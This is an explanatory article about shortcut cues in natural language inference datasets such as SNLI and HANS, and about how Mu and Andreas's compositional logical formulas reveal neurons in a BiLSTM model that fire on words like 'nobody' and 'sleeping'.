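# Logical formulas for neurons that reveal shortcuts in natural language inference models

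## Natural language inference, its known shortcuts, and the model that was examined

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A system receives a premise and a hypothesis and chooses one of three labels: *entailment* if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, *contradiction* if it can't be true, and *neutral* if the premise leaves the matter open. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have used the task to test language understanding, on the theory that a system can't label sentence pairs well without some understanding of what they mean.

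On the largest natural language inference (NLI) datasets, a neural network can label many pairs correctly by using a shortcut, a rule that predicts the label often enough in the training data without doing the inference. One such rule is to answer "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains the word *nobody*. Researchers first found these shortcuts by counting words in the datasets and testing models on tricky sentences. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) then searched for short logical formulas that describe when a single unit of a network switches on. In a small NLI model, many of these formulas were shortcuts that people could already recognise from the earlier work.

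### How crowd workers wrote the data

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), the dataset of 570,152 sentence pairs on which that model learned the task. Nearly all the premises are captions of Flickr photographs, gathered by an earlier project. About 2,500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a worked example and a caption without its photo, then wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false.

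| Part of the pair | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Premise | Two dogs are running through a field. |
| Hypothesis, entailment | There are animals outdoors. |
| Hypothesis, neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Hypothesis, contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

Using photographs mostly removed an old ambiguity, because both sentences in a pair had to describe the same scene. Without that requirement, "a boat sank in the Pacific" and "a boat sank in the Atlantic" contradict each other if they're about the same sinking, but the label is neutral if they aren't. Bowman and colleagues also had four more people label about a tenth of the pairs. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed for 58%.

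The individual labels are good, but the sentences taken together have a problem. Each worker wrote roughly 230 on average, and somebody who has to invent that many falls back on tricks. Most captions describe people doing something they couldn't do asleep, so "sleeping" makes a quick false caption for almost any of them. One of the five pairs that Bowman and colleagues drew at random to illustrate the corpus has a man inspecting a uniform as its premise and "The man is sleeping" as its hypothesis. All five annotators correctly chose contradiction. But once enough workers use the same trick, "sleeping" becomes a cue word, a word whose presence alone makes one label more likely, whatever the premise was.

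### Measuring the cue words

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, set out to measure these patterns, which they named annotation artifacts. Their tool was pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if the two were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) ÷ ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

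A value of zero means the word carries no information about the label. Dividing the top and bottom by p(word) gives a more convenient form: log [ p(label given word) ÷ p(label) ].

In the SNLI word list from *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018), for example, "sleeping" occurs 108 times, 88% of them under contradiction. The three labels are about equally common, so p(contradiction) is about one third. With natural logarithms, the PMI between "sleeping" and contradiction is ln(0.88 ÷ 0.333), or about 0.97. The maximum, for a word that occurs with only one label, is ln 3, or about 1.10. "Nobody" reaches it, because all 52 of its occurrences are under contradiction.

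A weakness of raw PMI is that a word with only five occurrences also reaches the maximum if all five happen to fall under the same label. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to the raw counts. The five-occurrence word then has counts of 105, 100 and 100 for the three labels, and its PMI falls to about 0.03. The PMI of a frequent cue changes little. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, found the phrase "nobody is" 1,784 times in the SNLI training data, always under contradiction, and the same smoothing only lowers its PMI from 1.10 to about 1.00.

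The words at the top of the smoothed ranking seem to reflect the strategies workers used to write the hypotheses. For entailment, workers replaced a specific word with a general one, so that a dog became an animal and a beach became "outdoors". For neutral, they added a detail that the caption couldn't confirm, either an adjective such as "tall" or "sad" or a reason with "because". For contradiction, they used negation ("nobody", "no", "never", "nothing") or said that people were sleeping. "Cat" also points to contradiction, probably because Flickr has so many photos of dogs. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions partly caused these patterns, since the worked example about the two dogs contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause, "to catch a stick". Sentence length also helps predict the label, since half of the hypotheses with twelve or more tokens (words and punctuation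 marks) are neutral.

### Classifiers that get only the hypothesis

Even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so a list of them doesn't show how large their combined effect is. Training a classifier on the hypotheses alone is a cruder test, but it measures that effect better. The classifier can't make inferences from premises it never sees, so if the hypotheses contained no clues to the label, it should score about 34% on SNLI, the same as always choosing the most common label.

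Gururangan and colleagues got 67.0% with fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses only which words and pairs of adjacent words occur. Poliak and colleagues got 69.0% with a neural network. They ran the same test on ten NLI datasets, and on six their classifier beat a baseline that always predicts the most common label, with the largest relative gain on SNLI. On SICK, where rules generated the sentences and people only labelled them, the classifier did not beat the baseline.

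The evidence doesn't clearly show that the harm comes from asking people to write hypotheses to order. One dataset that researchers had converted automatically from older annotations also gave a high score, 86.6% against a baseline of 65.4%. Part of that may reflect legitimate background knowledge, since no premise is needed to know that experts can be sentient and a campaign can't. Poliak and colleagues saw no general trend by method of construction.

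A comparison within one dataset is more informative. *IndoNLI* (2021) presents an Indonesian NLI dataset with one test set written by lay writers and another by experts. Negations made up all of the top three words by PMI in the lay set, but only one of the top three in the expert set. The paper concludes that the expert protocol reduced artifacts, but cautions that the expert set may have artifacts of its own that the models could not have learned, because the training data contained no expert-written examples.

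In December 2025 Román Jaimes repeated the hypothesis-only test on SNLI with ELECTRA-Small, a compact transformer (the type of network behind current language models). It reached 61.6% from the hypothesis alone and 89.4% from both sentences. This is a single-author preprint with one small model, but its hypothesis-only score is lower than the 2018 results, so a later architecture did not get more from the hypotheses. The cues are a property of the data, and a bag-of-words model could already pick up most of them in 2018.

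These scores support fewer conclusions about a model that gets both sentences than people sometimes draw. Román Jaimes argues that any accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% probably rests on spurious correlations. That seems too strong to me if accuracy is the only evidence, because a model with both sentences may label the "sleeping" pairs correctly by actually comparing them. Shortcuts may also account for some of the 27.8 points that the premise adds, since some shortcuts need both sentences.

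Gururangan and colleagues got more direct evidence about full models by splitting the SNLI test set in two. ESIM, a strong recurrent model of the time, scored 92.6% on the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 71.3% on the rest. This large drop is consistent with heavy use of cue words, but pairs without an obvious cue may also be harder for other reasons.

### HANS and the shortcuts that need both sentences

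Word overlap, the share of words that premise and hypothesis have in common, is a shortcut that no hypothesis-only test can detect. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test set for it, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). HANS targets three rules, each a special case of the one above it in the table. The last column gives the number of training pairs that support or contradict each rule in MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with more genres of text.

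| Rule | Answer "entailment" whenever... | A pair on which the rule fails | Pairs for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 1,274 / 72 |
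| Constituent | the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 1,004 / 58 |

The counts explain why a network would pick up these rules, since the overlap rule is right about eight times as often as it is wrong in the training data. Of the 261 pairs that contradict it, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis (for example, "I don't care" and "I care"), so a network can handle these exceptions by adding a negation cue to the rule, without learning about word order.

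For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose vocabulary that kept the sentences plausible, avoiding ones in which a book reads a student, for example. They also merged the neutral and contradiction labels into "non-entailment" because the distinction was unclear for many of the pairs.

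All four models they tested scored well on the ordinary MultiNLI test. On HANS, the models were almost always right where the rules gave the right answer. Where the rules failed, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, while random guessing would give 50%. BERT, the only transformer of the four, did somewhat better on two of the rules but stayed far below chance. ESIM is the most relevant here because it uses a bidirectional recurrent encoder, like the network that Mu and Andreas later examined. It processes the words in order, so it had the information it needed, but it still scored near zero on the cases where each of the three rules failed.

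These models were trained on MultiNLI, not SNLI, but the difference between the datasets is probably small. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), which introduced MultiNLI, describes SNLI's collection process as largely the same. In SNLI itself, Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. If the labels are equally common, about 96% of pairs with such hypotheses are entailments, which makes complete word overlap a stronger cue than "sleeping".

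### The network that Mu and Andreas probed

HANS and the hypothesis-only tests work on inputs and outputs. They can show that a model behaves *as if* it followed a rule, but not where in the network the rule is encoded, or whether it is encoded in any particular place. Mu and Andreas examined the units of a standard baseline network, trained on SNLI, one at a time. The network turns a pair of sentences into a label as follows.

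1. A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) encodes the premise. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word and carries a running state along; the bidirectional kind makes one pass in each direction. The result is a list of 512 numbers.
2. The hypothesis gets the same treatment, for another 512.
3. The network multiplies the two lists element by element, and also subtracts one from the other. Both sentence lists, the product and the difference, laid end to end, make 4 × 512 = 2,048 numbers.
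4. These pass through two layers of 1,024 neurons each.
5. A final softmax step turns the output of the second layer into three probabilities, one for each label.

This design is conventional. *Collecting Diverse Natural Language Inference Problems for Sentence Representation Evaluation* (2018) describes InferSent, a well-known model of the period, which joins its two sentence encodings in the same way. Poliak and colleagues built their hypothesis-only classifier by removing the premise from InferSent, so their 69.0% result comes from a model fairly similar to the probed network.

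A *neuron* here is one of the 1,024 units in a layer, and its *activation* is the single number it produces for a given pair of sentences. The neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero (the ReLU operation). A neuron is naturally described as off when its activation is zero and on when it is positive.

In the last hidden layer each neuron also has three *class weights*, one for each label. The score of a label is the sum, over all 1,024 neurons, of activation times class weight, plus a constant:

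score(label) = constant(label) + Σ activation(n) × weight(n, label)

The softmax raises *e* to each score and divides by the total, so that the three results add up to one. Unit 99, for example, has class weights of 0.043 for entailment, −0.029 for neutral and −0.021 for contradiction. On a pair about a woman riding a bike, its activation was 19.13, which added about 0.82 to the entailment score and subtracted about 0.55 from the neutral score. With everything else held fixed, the ratio of entailment's probability to neutral's was about four times what it would have been with the neuron off.

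This arithmetic works so directly only in the last hidden layer, where only the softmax comes between a neuron and the answer. Mu and Andreas had another reason for choosing that layer. Earlier studies of single neurons in language models had mostly examined the recurrent part, where units respond to individual words as the model reads the sentence. In most NLI models, those units are far from the representation that decides the label. A neuron in the last hidden layer gives one number for the whole pair, so it can respond to a relation between the two sentences, such as word overlap, as well as to a word in one of them. Studying this layer doesn't show how the earlier layers build up what it contains, which Mu and Andreas list among their unanswered questions.

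The fourth NeurIPS reviewer of *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) called NLI a problematic stand-in for language processing. The reviewer argued that NLI corpora are not very well designed or built because inference is complex, and that a corpus for something like coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing) would be a more trustworthy guide to meaning. Mu and Andreas replied that they had chosen NLI for precisely this reason. Others had already shown that NLI models learn shallow rules, and they wanted to see how individual neurons carry out those rules.

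I think known shortcuts are a good way to check the method. A neuron whose formula includes "nobody" is stronger evidence of a shortcut when independent word counts had already identified that word. But Mu and Andreas put word overlap on the list of properties a formula could mention because McCoy and colleagues had reported the overlap shortcut, and no formula could have included a shortcut that was missing from the list.

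## How a formula is found for one neuron

The search for a formula involves comparing two lists of yes-or-no answers. One records whether the neuron was on for each input in a probing dataset, a collection of labelled inputs used only for this comparison. The other records whether a candidate description is true of the same inputs. The best description is the one whose list most closely matches the neuron's. Researchers first did this for image networks, with descriptions of a single concept.

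### One concept for each neuron

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled Broden, a collection of images labelled for more than a thousand concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels where a concept appears. A unit in an image network responds at some places in a picture and not at others, so Bau and colleagues could check whether its strongest responses fell on the pixels for a concept such as "water" or "bed".

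They counted a unit as on at the 0.5% of locations, across the whole collection, where its activation was highest. They then scored every concept by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU(neuron, concept) = (inputs where the neuron is on and the concept is true) ÷ (inputs where at least one of these holds)

Each pixel is an input for an image network, and each sentence pair is an input for the NLI network. The score runs from 0 to 1. A concept that is true of every input gets a low score because it makes the union very large, even though it covers all the inputs where the neuron is on. A very narrow concept also gets a low score because it leaves out most of the inputs where the neuron is on, even if it is never true when the neuron is off.

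Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if its IoU score was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, but they report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors in each network without changing how the networks ranked. They also had human raters check the labels against the image patches that activated each unit most strongly. For the interpretable units in the last convolutional layer of a scene-recognition network, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that people had written.

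Single units may not be the right things to label. Concepts might lie along almost any direction in activation space, and then a random mixture of units would match a concept as often as a single unit does. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating a layer of 256 units, which replaces every unit with a mixture of all of them and loses no information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so in that network, at least, single units matched concepts better than mixtures did. Mu and Andreas did not report the same test for their NLI network.

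Even the best single label can be misleading. Unit 106 of the image network that Mu and Andreas examined is labeled "bullring" with an IoU score of 0.05, just enough to count as a bullring detector by the 2017 standard. When they allowed ten concepts, the description included pitches, baseball fields, and tennis, volleyball and badminton courts, but excluded football fields, and the score rose to 0.17. The unit seems to respond to sports grounds in general. Bau and colleagues knew that one unit could detect several concepts, but their analysis kept only the top-ranked label.

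A single label is even more limiting for sentence pairs, because many of the interesting conditions involve both sentences. For example, a condition as simple as "the hypothesis mentions sleeping and the premise doesn't" requires two concepts and a negation.

### From concepts to formulas

Mu and Andreas kept the IoU score but replaced the single concept with a formula of concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT. Like a concept, a formula is true or false of each input, so the same equation can score it. A formula's length is the number of concepts it contains, so Network Dissection is the special case of length 1.

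There are far too many formulas to try them all. Mu and Andreas used beam search, a standard shortcut that keeps a short list of the best candidates (the beam) and extends only those:

1. Score every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of the ten with every available concept, using OR, AND and AND NOT.
3. Score the new formulas and keep the ten best.
4. Repeat until the formulas reach the maximum length, then choose the one with the highest score.

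Mu and Andreas illustrate the method with unit 483 of the image network. "Water" scores 0.14 and "river" 0.08. "Water OR river" scores 0.15, and adding "AND NOT blue" raises the score to 0.16 in their diagram, although another figure in the paper gives 0.13 for the same formula. "NOT blue" alone scores only 0.004, because most pixels aren't blue and the unit is on at only 0.5% of all pixels. It helps only when the rest of the formula already restricts the match to water.

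Extending a formula with OR can only add inputs to the set it covers, while extending it with AND or AND NOT can only remove them. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) splits the union into the inputs where the neuron is on and the formula's "extras", the inputs where the formula is true but the neuron is off. This split makes it easy to work out when an extension raises the score.

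Call the current intersection I and the current union U, so that the score is I ÷ U. Suppose that an OR adds *a* inputs where the neuron is on and *b* extras. The new score is (I + a) ÷ (U + b), which is higher than the old one exactly when

a ÷ b > I ÷ U

The ratio of hits to extras that the new concept adds must therefore be higher than the current score. At a score of 0.12, one hit for every eight extras is enough, since 1 ÷ 8 is 0.125, so a low-scoring formula can improve by adding a concept that is mostly wrong. AND NOT raises the score when the ratio of hits lost to extras removed is lower than the current score.

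The way the search builds formulas also rules some of them out. Mu and Andreas define formulas so that any two can be combined, but at each step the search attaches only one new concept to everything it has built so far. Consider a rule for mismatched people:

(pre:man AND hyp:woman) OR (pre:woman AND hyp:man)

Here *pre:* marks a word in the premise and *hyp:* marks a word in the hypothesis. Adding one concept at a time cannot produce this formula, because the last step would have to join two pairs of concepts. If a neuron followed this formula exactly, the search could find one half of it but would have to approximate the rest.

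### What a formula can mention

For the NLI network, the probing dataset is the SNLI validation set, which contains 10,000 sentence pairs kept separate from the training data. Mu and Andreas counted a neuron as on when its activation was above zero, so an activation of 0.1 counts the same as one of 30. With this cut-off, some neurons can be on much more often than others, whereas each unit in the image network is on at 0.5% of locations.

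The available concepts are almost all about the presence of a word or a type of word.

| Concept | Examples | Number |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 2,000 commonest words is in the premise, or in the hypothesis | pre:man, hyp:nobody | 4,000 |
| A part of speech is in the premise, or in the hypothesis | pre:NN (a singular noun), hyp:JJ (an adjective) | about 100 |
| Word overlap is above 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% | overlap-75% | 4 |

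The part-of-speech tags come from spaCy, a software library that labels words automatically. The tag IN, which appears in many of the formulas, stands mainly for prepositions, and PRP$ stands for possessives such as "their".

Mu and Andreas measured word overlap as the number of distinct words the two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either, the same kind of ratio as the IoU score. This is stricter than the lexical overlap rule in HANS. The HANS rule applies to the premise "The doctor near the actor danced" and the hypothesis "The actor danced" because the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. But the sentences share only three of five distinct words, so their overlap is 60%, which is above the 50% threshold and below the 75% one. With a longer premise, the overlap could fall below 50% even if the premise still contained every word of the hypothesis.

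Another operator, NEIGHBORS, lets a formula refer to a group of similar words. It uses GloVe, a published set of word vectors, each a list of numbers based on the words that a given word tends to occur with. NEIGHBORS(hyp:couch) is true if the hypothesis contains any of the five words closest to "couch" by cosine distance, a measure of the angle between two vectors. This term comes first in the formula for unit 133 and takes up only one of its five places, though it covers several words. Close neighbours don't always have similar meanings, since opposites often occur in the same contexts.

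The inventory leaves out some properties that predict the label. Long hypotheses are more often neutral in SNLI, for example, but the inventory has no concept for sentence length. If a neuron responded to length, the search would have to describe it with words and tags that are common in long hypotheses, and a reader could easily mistake it for a neuron that responds to prepositions. The inventory also lacks concepts for word order and pairs of adjacent words. Bau and colleagues had warned about this limit in images, where a unit that matches an understandable concept scores poorly if Broden has no label for it.

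### A worked example with ten pairs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron is on for six of ten sentence pairs. It is on for pairs 1 to 3, where the hypothesis claims that someone is sleeping and the premise doesn't mention it, and for pairs 4 and 5, where the hypothesis contains "nobody". It is also on for pair 8, for some reason that none of the three concepts captures. It is off for the other four pairs, including pair 6, where both sentences mention sleeping, and pair 7, where only the premise does.

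| | Pairs where it is on or true | Intersection | Union | IoU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The neuron | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 | | | |
| hyp:sleeping | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 3 | 7 | 0.43 |
| hyp:nobody | 4, 5 | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| pre:sleeping | 6, 7 | 0 | 8 | 0.00 |
| hyp:sleeping AND NOT pre:sleeping | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.50 |
| hyp:sleeping OR hyp:nobody | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 7 | 0.71 |
| (hyp:sleeping OR hyp:nobody) AND NOT pre:sleeping | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 6 | 0.83 |

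The best single concept is hyp:sleeping. It covers three of the six pairs where the neuron is on, but also pair 6, where the neuron is off. Adding AND NOT pre:sleeping removes pair 6 and raises the score to 0.50. Adding OR hyp:nobody instead keeps pair 6 but covers two more pairs where the neuron is on, raising the score to 0.71. The search then adds AND NOT pre:sleeping to that formula, which removes pair 6 and raises the score to 0.83.

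The concept pre:sleeping scored zero at the start because the neuron was off for both pairs that the concept covers. It still entered the final formula because the search tries every concept as an extension, not just the ten that scored best alone. The final formula does not cover pair 8. With the full inventory, the search would probably find a word that occurs in pair 8 and in none of the other nine pairs. Adding that word with OR would give a perfect score, even if the word had nothing to do with the neuron. Chance matches like this would be very common in a sample of ten pairs, but they are less likely to add much to the score when there are 10,000.

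### How many formulas the search tries

La Rosa and Gilpin give a general count for formulas whose concepts are all different and which grow by one concept at a time. With three ways of attaching a concept (OR, AND and AND NOT) and about 4,100 concepts, the number of formulas with exactly three concepts is

3 × 3 × 4,100 × 4,099 × 4,098 ≈ 620 billion

This count treats "A OR B" and "B OR A" as two formulas. Under these rules, any three concepts can be combined in 54 ways, but only 23 of them are logically distinct, so removing the duplicates leaves about 260 billion formulas. Checking each one against 10,000 sentence pairs would take more than 10¹⁵ comparisons per neuron.

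Beam search scores far fewer formulas. It scores the 4,100 single concepts, then about 10 × 3 × 4,100 = 123,000 formulas of length 2 and about as many of length 3, for a total of roughly 250,000. At length 3, it tries about one in five million of the formulas in the larger count. These figures leave out NEIGHBORS, which would nearly double the number of building blocks and the work for the beam, but would increase the number of possible length-3 formulas almost eightfold.

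The fraction is less of a limitation than it sounds, because each of the 123,000 formulas the search tries extends a shorter one that was already among the ten best. The search can still miss a good formula whose parts score poorly on their own. La Rosa and Gilpin found that in vision models, 10–40% of beam-search formulas were not the best available when concepts overlapped.

### How many neurons the results rest on

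Many of the 1,024 neurons in the last hidden layer are "dead", meaning they hardly ever switch on. Mu and Andreas analyzed only neurons that were on for at least 500 (5%) of the 10,000 pairs. They don't say how many neurons that left, but it can be estimated fairly closely from their statistics on how often neurons share a formula.

| Maximum formula length | NLI: neurons per distinct formula | NLI: formulas used once | Vision: neurons per distinct formula | Vision: formulas used once |
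|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.30 | 39% | 2.61 | 42% |
| 3 | 1.20 | 86% | 1.03 | 97% |
| 5 | 1.04 | 96% | 1.01 | 99% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |

Mu and Andreas also list the ten most repeated NLI labels at length 1. The top three are pre:NN with 17 neurons, hyp:NN with 14 and hyp:IN with 8. The list accounts for 59 neurons, and its last entries have two neurons each, so any repeated label not on the list must have exactly two.

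Let D be the number of distinct labels. Then 0.39 × D of them have one neuron each, and 0.61 × D − 10 are repeated labels outside the list, with two neurons each. The total number of neurons is

59 + 2 × (0.61 × D − 10) + 0.39 × D = 39 + 1.61 × D

The average is 3.30 neurons per label, so this total must also equal 3.30 × D. Solving for D gives 23.1, and since D is a whole number, it must be 23. Nine labels are then used once and four repeated labels are missing from the list, so there are 59 + 8 + 9 = 76 neurons. Dividing 76 by 23 gives the 3.30 in the table.

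The other rows agree or nearly agree with a total of 76 neurons. At length 5, Mu and Andreas report three formulas with two neurons each. If there are 76 neurons, the other 70 each have their own formula, for a total of 73 formulas. That gives 1.04 neurons per formula, with 96% of formulas used once, as in the table. However, any number of neurons from 70 to 88 would fit this row. At length 3, the same calculation gives 1.21 neurons per formula, while the table has 1.20, so the true number of neurons might be slightly higher than 76.

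The paper's appendix allows a rough check that doesn't use the table. It shows, in order, the first 25 neurons that pass the filter, leaving out those already illustrated in the main text, and ends at unit 390. The main text illustrates four more in that range (units 15, 39, 99 and 133), which makes 29 among the first 391 units. The same rate across all 1,024 would again give 76. This total is an inference, not a figure from Mu and Andreas, but they have published their code, so rerunning the analysis could settle it.

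If the estimate is right, the overall statistics for the NLI network cover about 7% of the layer. The labels for these neurons are also rather uninformative at length 1. For 31 of the 76 neurons, the label means only that one of the sentences contains a singular noun, partly because a very common concept scores well against any neuron that is often on.

Longer formulas give more detail, and Mu and Andreas take the rise in unique formulas as a sign that the neurons are significantly specialised. Some of that rise is inevitable, because with hundreds of billions of formulas available at length 3, two neurons can behave almost identically and still get different ones. For example, four neurons share the formula "pre:NN AND NOT overlap-50% AND NOT hyp:outside", and two others have the same formula with hyp:NN in place of pre:NN. The table counts these as different formulas, but they probably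 cover many of the same pairs, since most captions and most hypotheses contain a singular noun.

Unit 39, the neuron for "nobody", may not pass the filter. Its formula requires "nobody" in the hypothesis and has an IoU score of 0.465. An IoU score can't be higher than the number of pairs the formula covers divided by the number where the neuron is on. If unit 39 were on for 500 of the 10,000 pairs, the 5% threshold, at least 233 hypotheses would have to contain "nobody". But "nobody is" appears 1,784 times in about 550,000 training pairs, or roughly 32 times per 10,000, which is far too few even allowing for other uses of the word. Unit 39 is probably on for about a hundred pairs or fewer, and without it the rough check above gives 73 neurons instead of 76. A 5% threshold would exclude any neuron that responded only to a rare cue word, however closely its formula matched.

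## Neurons that fire on cue words: "nobody", "sleeping", "man" and "not"

Unit 39 is on for many of the hypotheses that contain "nobody", and its class weights push the answer towards contradiction. It is tempting to add that the network calls these pairs contradictions because of unit 39. That is a separate claim, though, and it needs a different kind of evidence. Three claims about a neuron and a cue word are easy to run together:

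- The neuron *fires* on the word if it tends to be on when the word is present and off otherwise. The IoU score is evidence for this.
- The neuron *favours* a label if that label has the highest of its three class weights. In the last hidden layer, the weights settle this exactly.
- The model *relies* on the neuron if its answers would change with the neuron switched off. Neither the formula nor the weights can establish this.

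For the second claim, only the differences between the class weights matter, because adding the same amount to all three scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. Unit 39's weight is only 0.047 for contradiction, but it is −0.117 for entailment, a difference of 0.164. Each 10-point increase in activation therefore multiplies the ratio of contradiction's probability to entailment's by *e*^1.64, or about 5.

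Mu and Andreas give formulas of up to five concepts for these seven neurons:

| Unit | Formula | IoU score | Entailment weight | Neutral weight | Contradiction weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | hyp:nobody AND NOT pre:hair AND NOT pre:RB AND NOT pre:'s | 0.465 | −0.117 | −0.053 | 0.047 |
| 15 | (hyp:eating OR hyp:sitting OR hyp:sleeping OR hyp:sits) AND NOT pre:sits | 0.239 | −0.083 | −0.059 | 0.086 |
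| 870 | (((pre:man AND NOT hyp:man) OR hyp:eating) AND NOT pre:woman) OR hyp:dancing | 0.123 | −0.046 | −0.021 | 0.040 |
| 302 | hyp:for OR hyp:to OR hyp:home OR hyp:after OR hyp:their | 0.226 | −0.053 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| 386 | (hyp:IN AND overlap-75%) OR hyp:not OR hyp:no OR hyp:only | 0.198 | −0.075 | 0.014 | 0.060 |
| 362 | hyp:outdoors OR hyp:outside OR hyp:near OR hyp:there OR hyp:not | 0.188 | 0.041 | −0.027 | −0.062 |
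| 941 | hyp:inside OR hyp:not OR hyp:indoors OR hyp:moving OR hyp:something | 0.151 | 0.086 | −0.030 | −0.023 |

### "Nobody" and "sleeping"

Of the seven neurons, unit 39 has the strongest evidence that it fires on its word. Its score of 0.465 means that it was on for at least 46.5% of the pairs that fit the formula, and the formula fit at least 46.5% of the pairs where it was on. If those two shares are equal, both are about 63%. For unit 870, which scored 0.123, the same calculation gives about 22%.

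The three exclusions in unit 39's formula look odd and may well be accidents of small numbers, so hyp:nobody is the part to take seriously. RB is the tag for an adverb, *'s* is a possessive or a shortened "is", and there's no obvious reason why a neuron for "nobody" should be off when the caption mentions hair. The smallest whole numbers that give a score of 0.465 are 20 pairs out of 43, and the true counts are probably not much larger, because "nobody" is so rare in SNLI. With so few pairs, a single one is enough to put a word into the formula. Suppose the formula had 20 hits in a union of 44, a score of 0.455, and one of its extras had a caption that mentioned hair. Adding AND NOT pre:hair would remove that pair and raise the score to 0.465.

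Unit 15 fires on a group of verbs. In one example pair, the premise describes a person walking through an airport, and the hypothesis describes a woman sitting in a lobby, waiting for the doctor. In another, the premise describes a man jumping over another man, and the hypothesis describes two men sitting down to watch a game. The model correctly labelled both pairs as contradictions. On the airport pair, the neuron's activation was 30.68, which multiplied the ratio of contradiction to entailment by about 180.

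Mu and Andreas describe unit 15 as responding to "sitting only in hypothesis", but its formula is looser because the exclusion at the end applies only to the word "sits". If the premise and the hypothesis both have a man who "is sitting", the formula is still true, even though the pair could easily be an entailment. Perhaps the neuron does compare the two sentences properly and the search had no room left for a second exclusion, but the formula alone isn't enough to tell.

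The words in these two formulas match earlier counts of cue words well. Mu and Andreas point out that "nobody" and "sleeping" are the two words that Gururangan and colleagues found to be most strongly tied to contradiction. "Sitting" may come from the example shown to SNLI's writers, which gave "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the definitely false caption. A similar neuron, unit 133, has words close to "couch" in its formula. The example probably influenced the writers, though this doesn't prove that they copied it.

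A neuron can also respond to words that aren't in its formula. One neuron in the appendix to Mu and Andreas's paper has "sleeping" in its formula, but it reached an activation of 42.99 on a pair about two boys jumping on a trampoline, with the hypothesis "the boys are asleep". The network uses a representation of each word, and words with similar meanings can have similar representations.

### "Man" in one sentence and not in the other

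Unit 870 is different because "man" in a caption doesn't indicate the label by itself. The unit's formula mainly describes a relation between the sentences, in which the premise contains "man" and the hypothesis doesn't. A classifier given only the hypothesis could never learn this. Mu and Andreas call the neuron gender-sensitive and count it among several that fire for contradiction when "man" appears in the premise but not in the hypothesis.

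Taken literally, that would be a poor rule. If a writer changes "a man riding a bike" to "a person riding a bike", the pair fits the formula but is an entailment.

The two example pairs suggest that the neuron responds to something more sensible, the replacement of a male person with a female one. In one pair, a man in a hat is working with flowers, and the hypothesis says that women are working with flowers. In the other, a guy is pointing at a giant blackberry, and the hypothesis says that a woman is tearing down a giant display. The formula is false for the blackberry pair, since "guy" isn't "man", yet the neuron's activation was higher there (29.31) than for the flowers (27.64). Because the two sentences of an SNLI pair are supposed to describe the same scene, such a replacement is a fairly good reason to answer "contradiction".

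The search would have had trouble finding this description. The obvious candidate, pre:man AND hyp:woman, misses both examples, because one has "guy" in the premise and the other has "women" in the hypothesis. A formula that covers both is

(pre:man OR pre:guy) AND (hyp:woman OR hyp:women)

but the search can't build a formula of this shape. NEIGHBORS would probably not help either, since "woman" is likely to be among the nearest words to "man". So unit 870 may be less crude than its formula. Two examples are thin evidence for that, however, and the formula's other words, "eating" and "dancing", have nothing to do with gender.

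### Purposes, destinations and owners

Unit 302 favours neutral, and its formula consists of small words that seem to have little to do with inference. The three example pairs in Mu and Andreas make sense of them:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| A toddler is walking along a path. | The toddler is walking to his mom. | 33.80 |
| Schoolgirls in uniform are walking along a street. | The girls are walking home from school. | 30.83 |
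| A pale dog is running down a path. | The dog is running towards his owner. | 28.92 |

Each hypothesis repeats the caption and adds where the walker or runner is going. A photograph of a toddler on a path may not show who is waiting at the end, or whether that person is the toddler's mother. A writer could therefore produce a neutral caption for almost any photo by adding a purpose, a destination or a relationship. English usually introduces these with words such as "to", "for" and "their".

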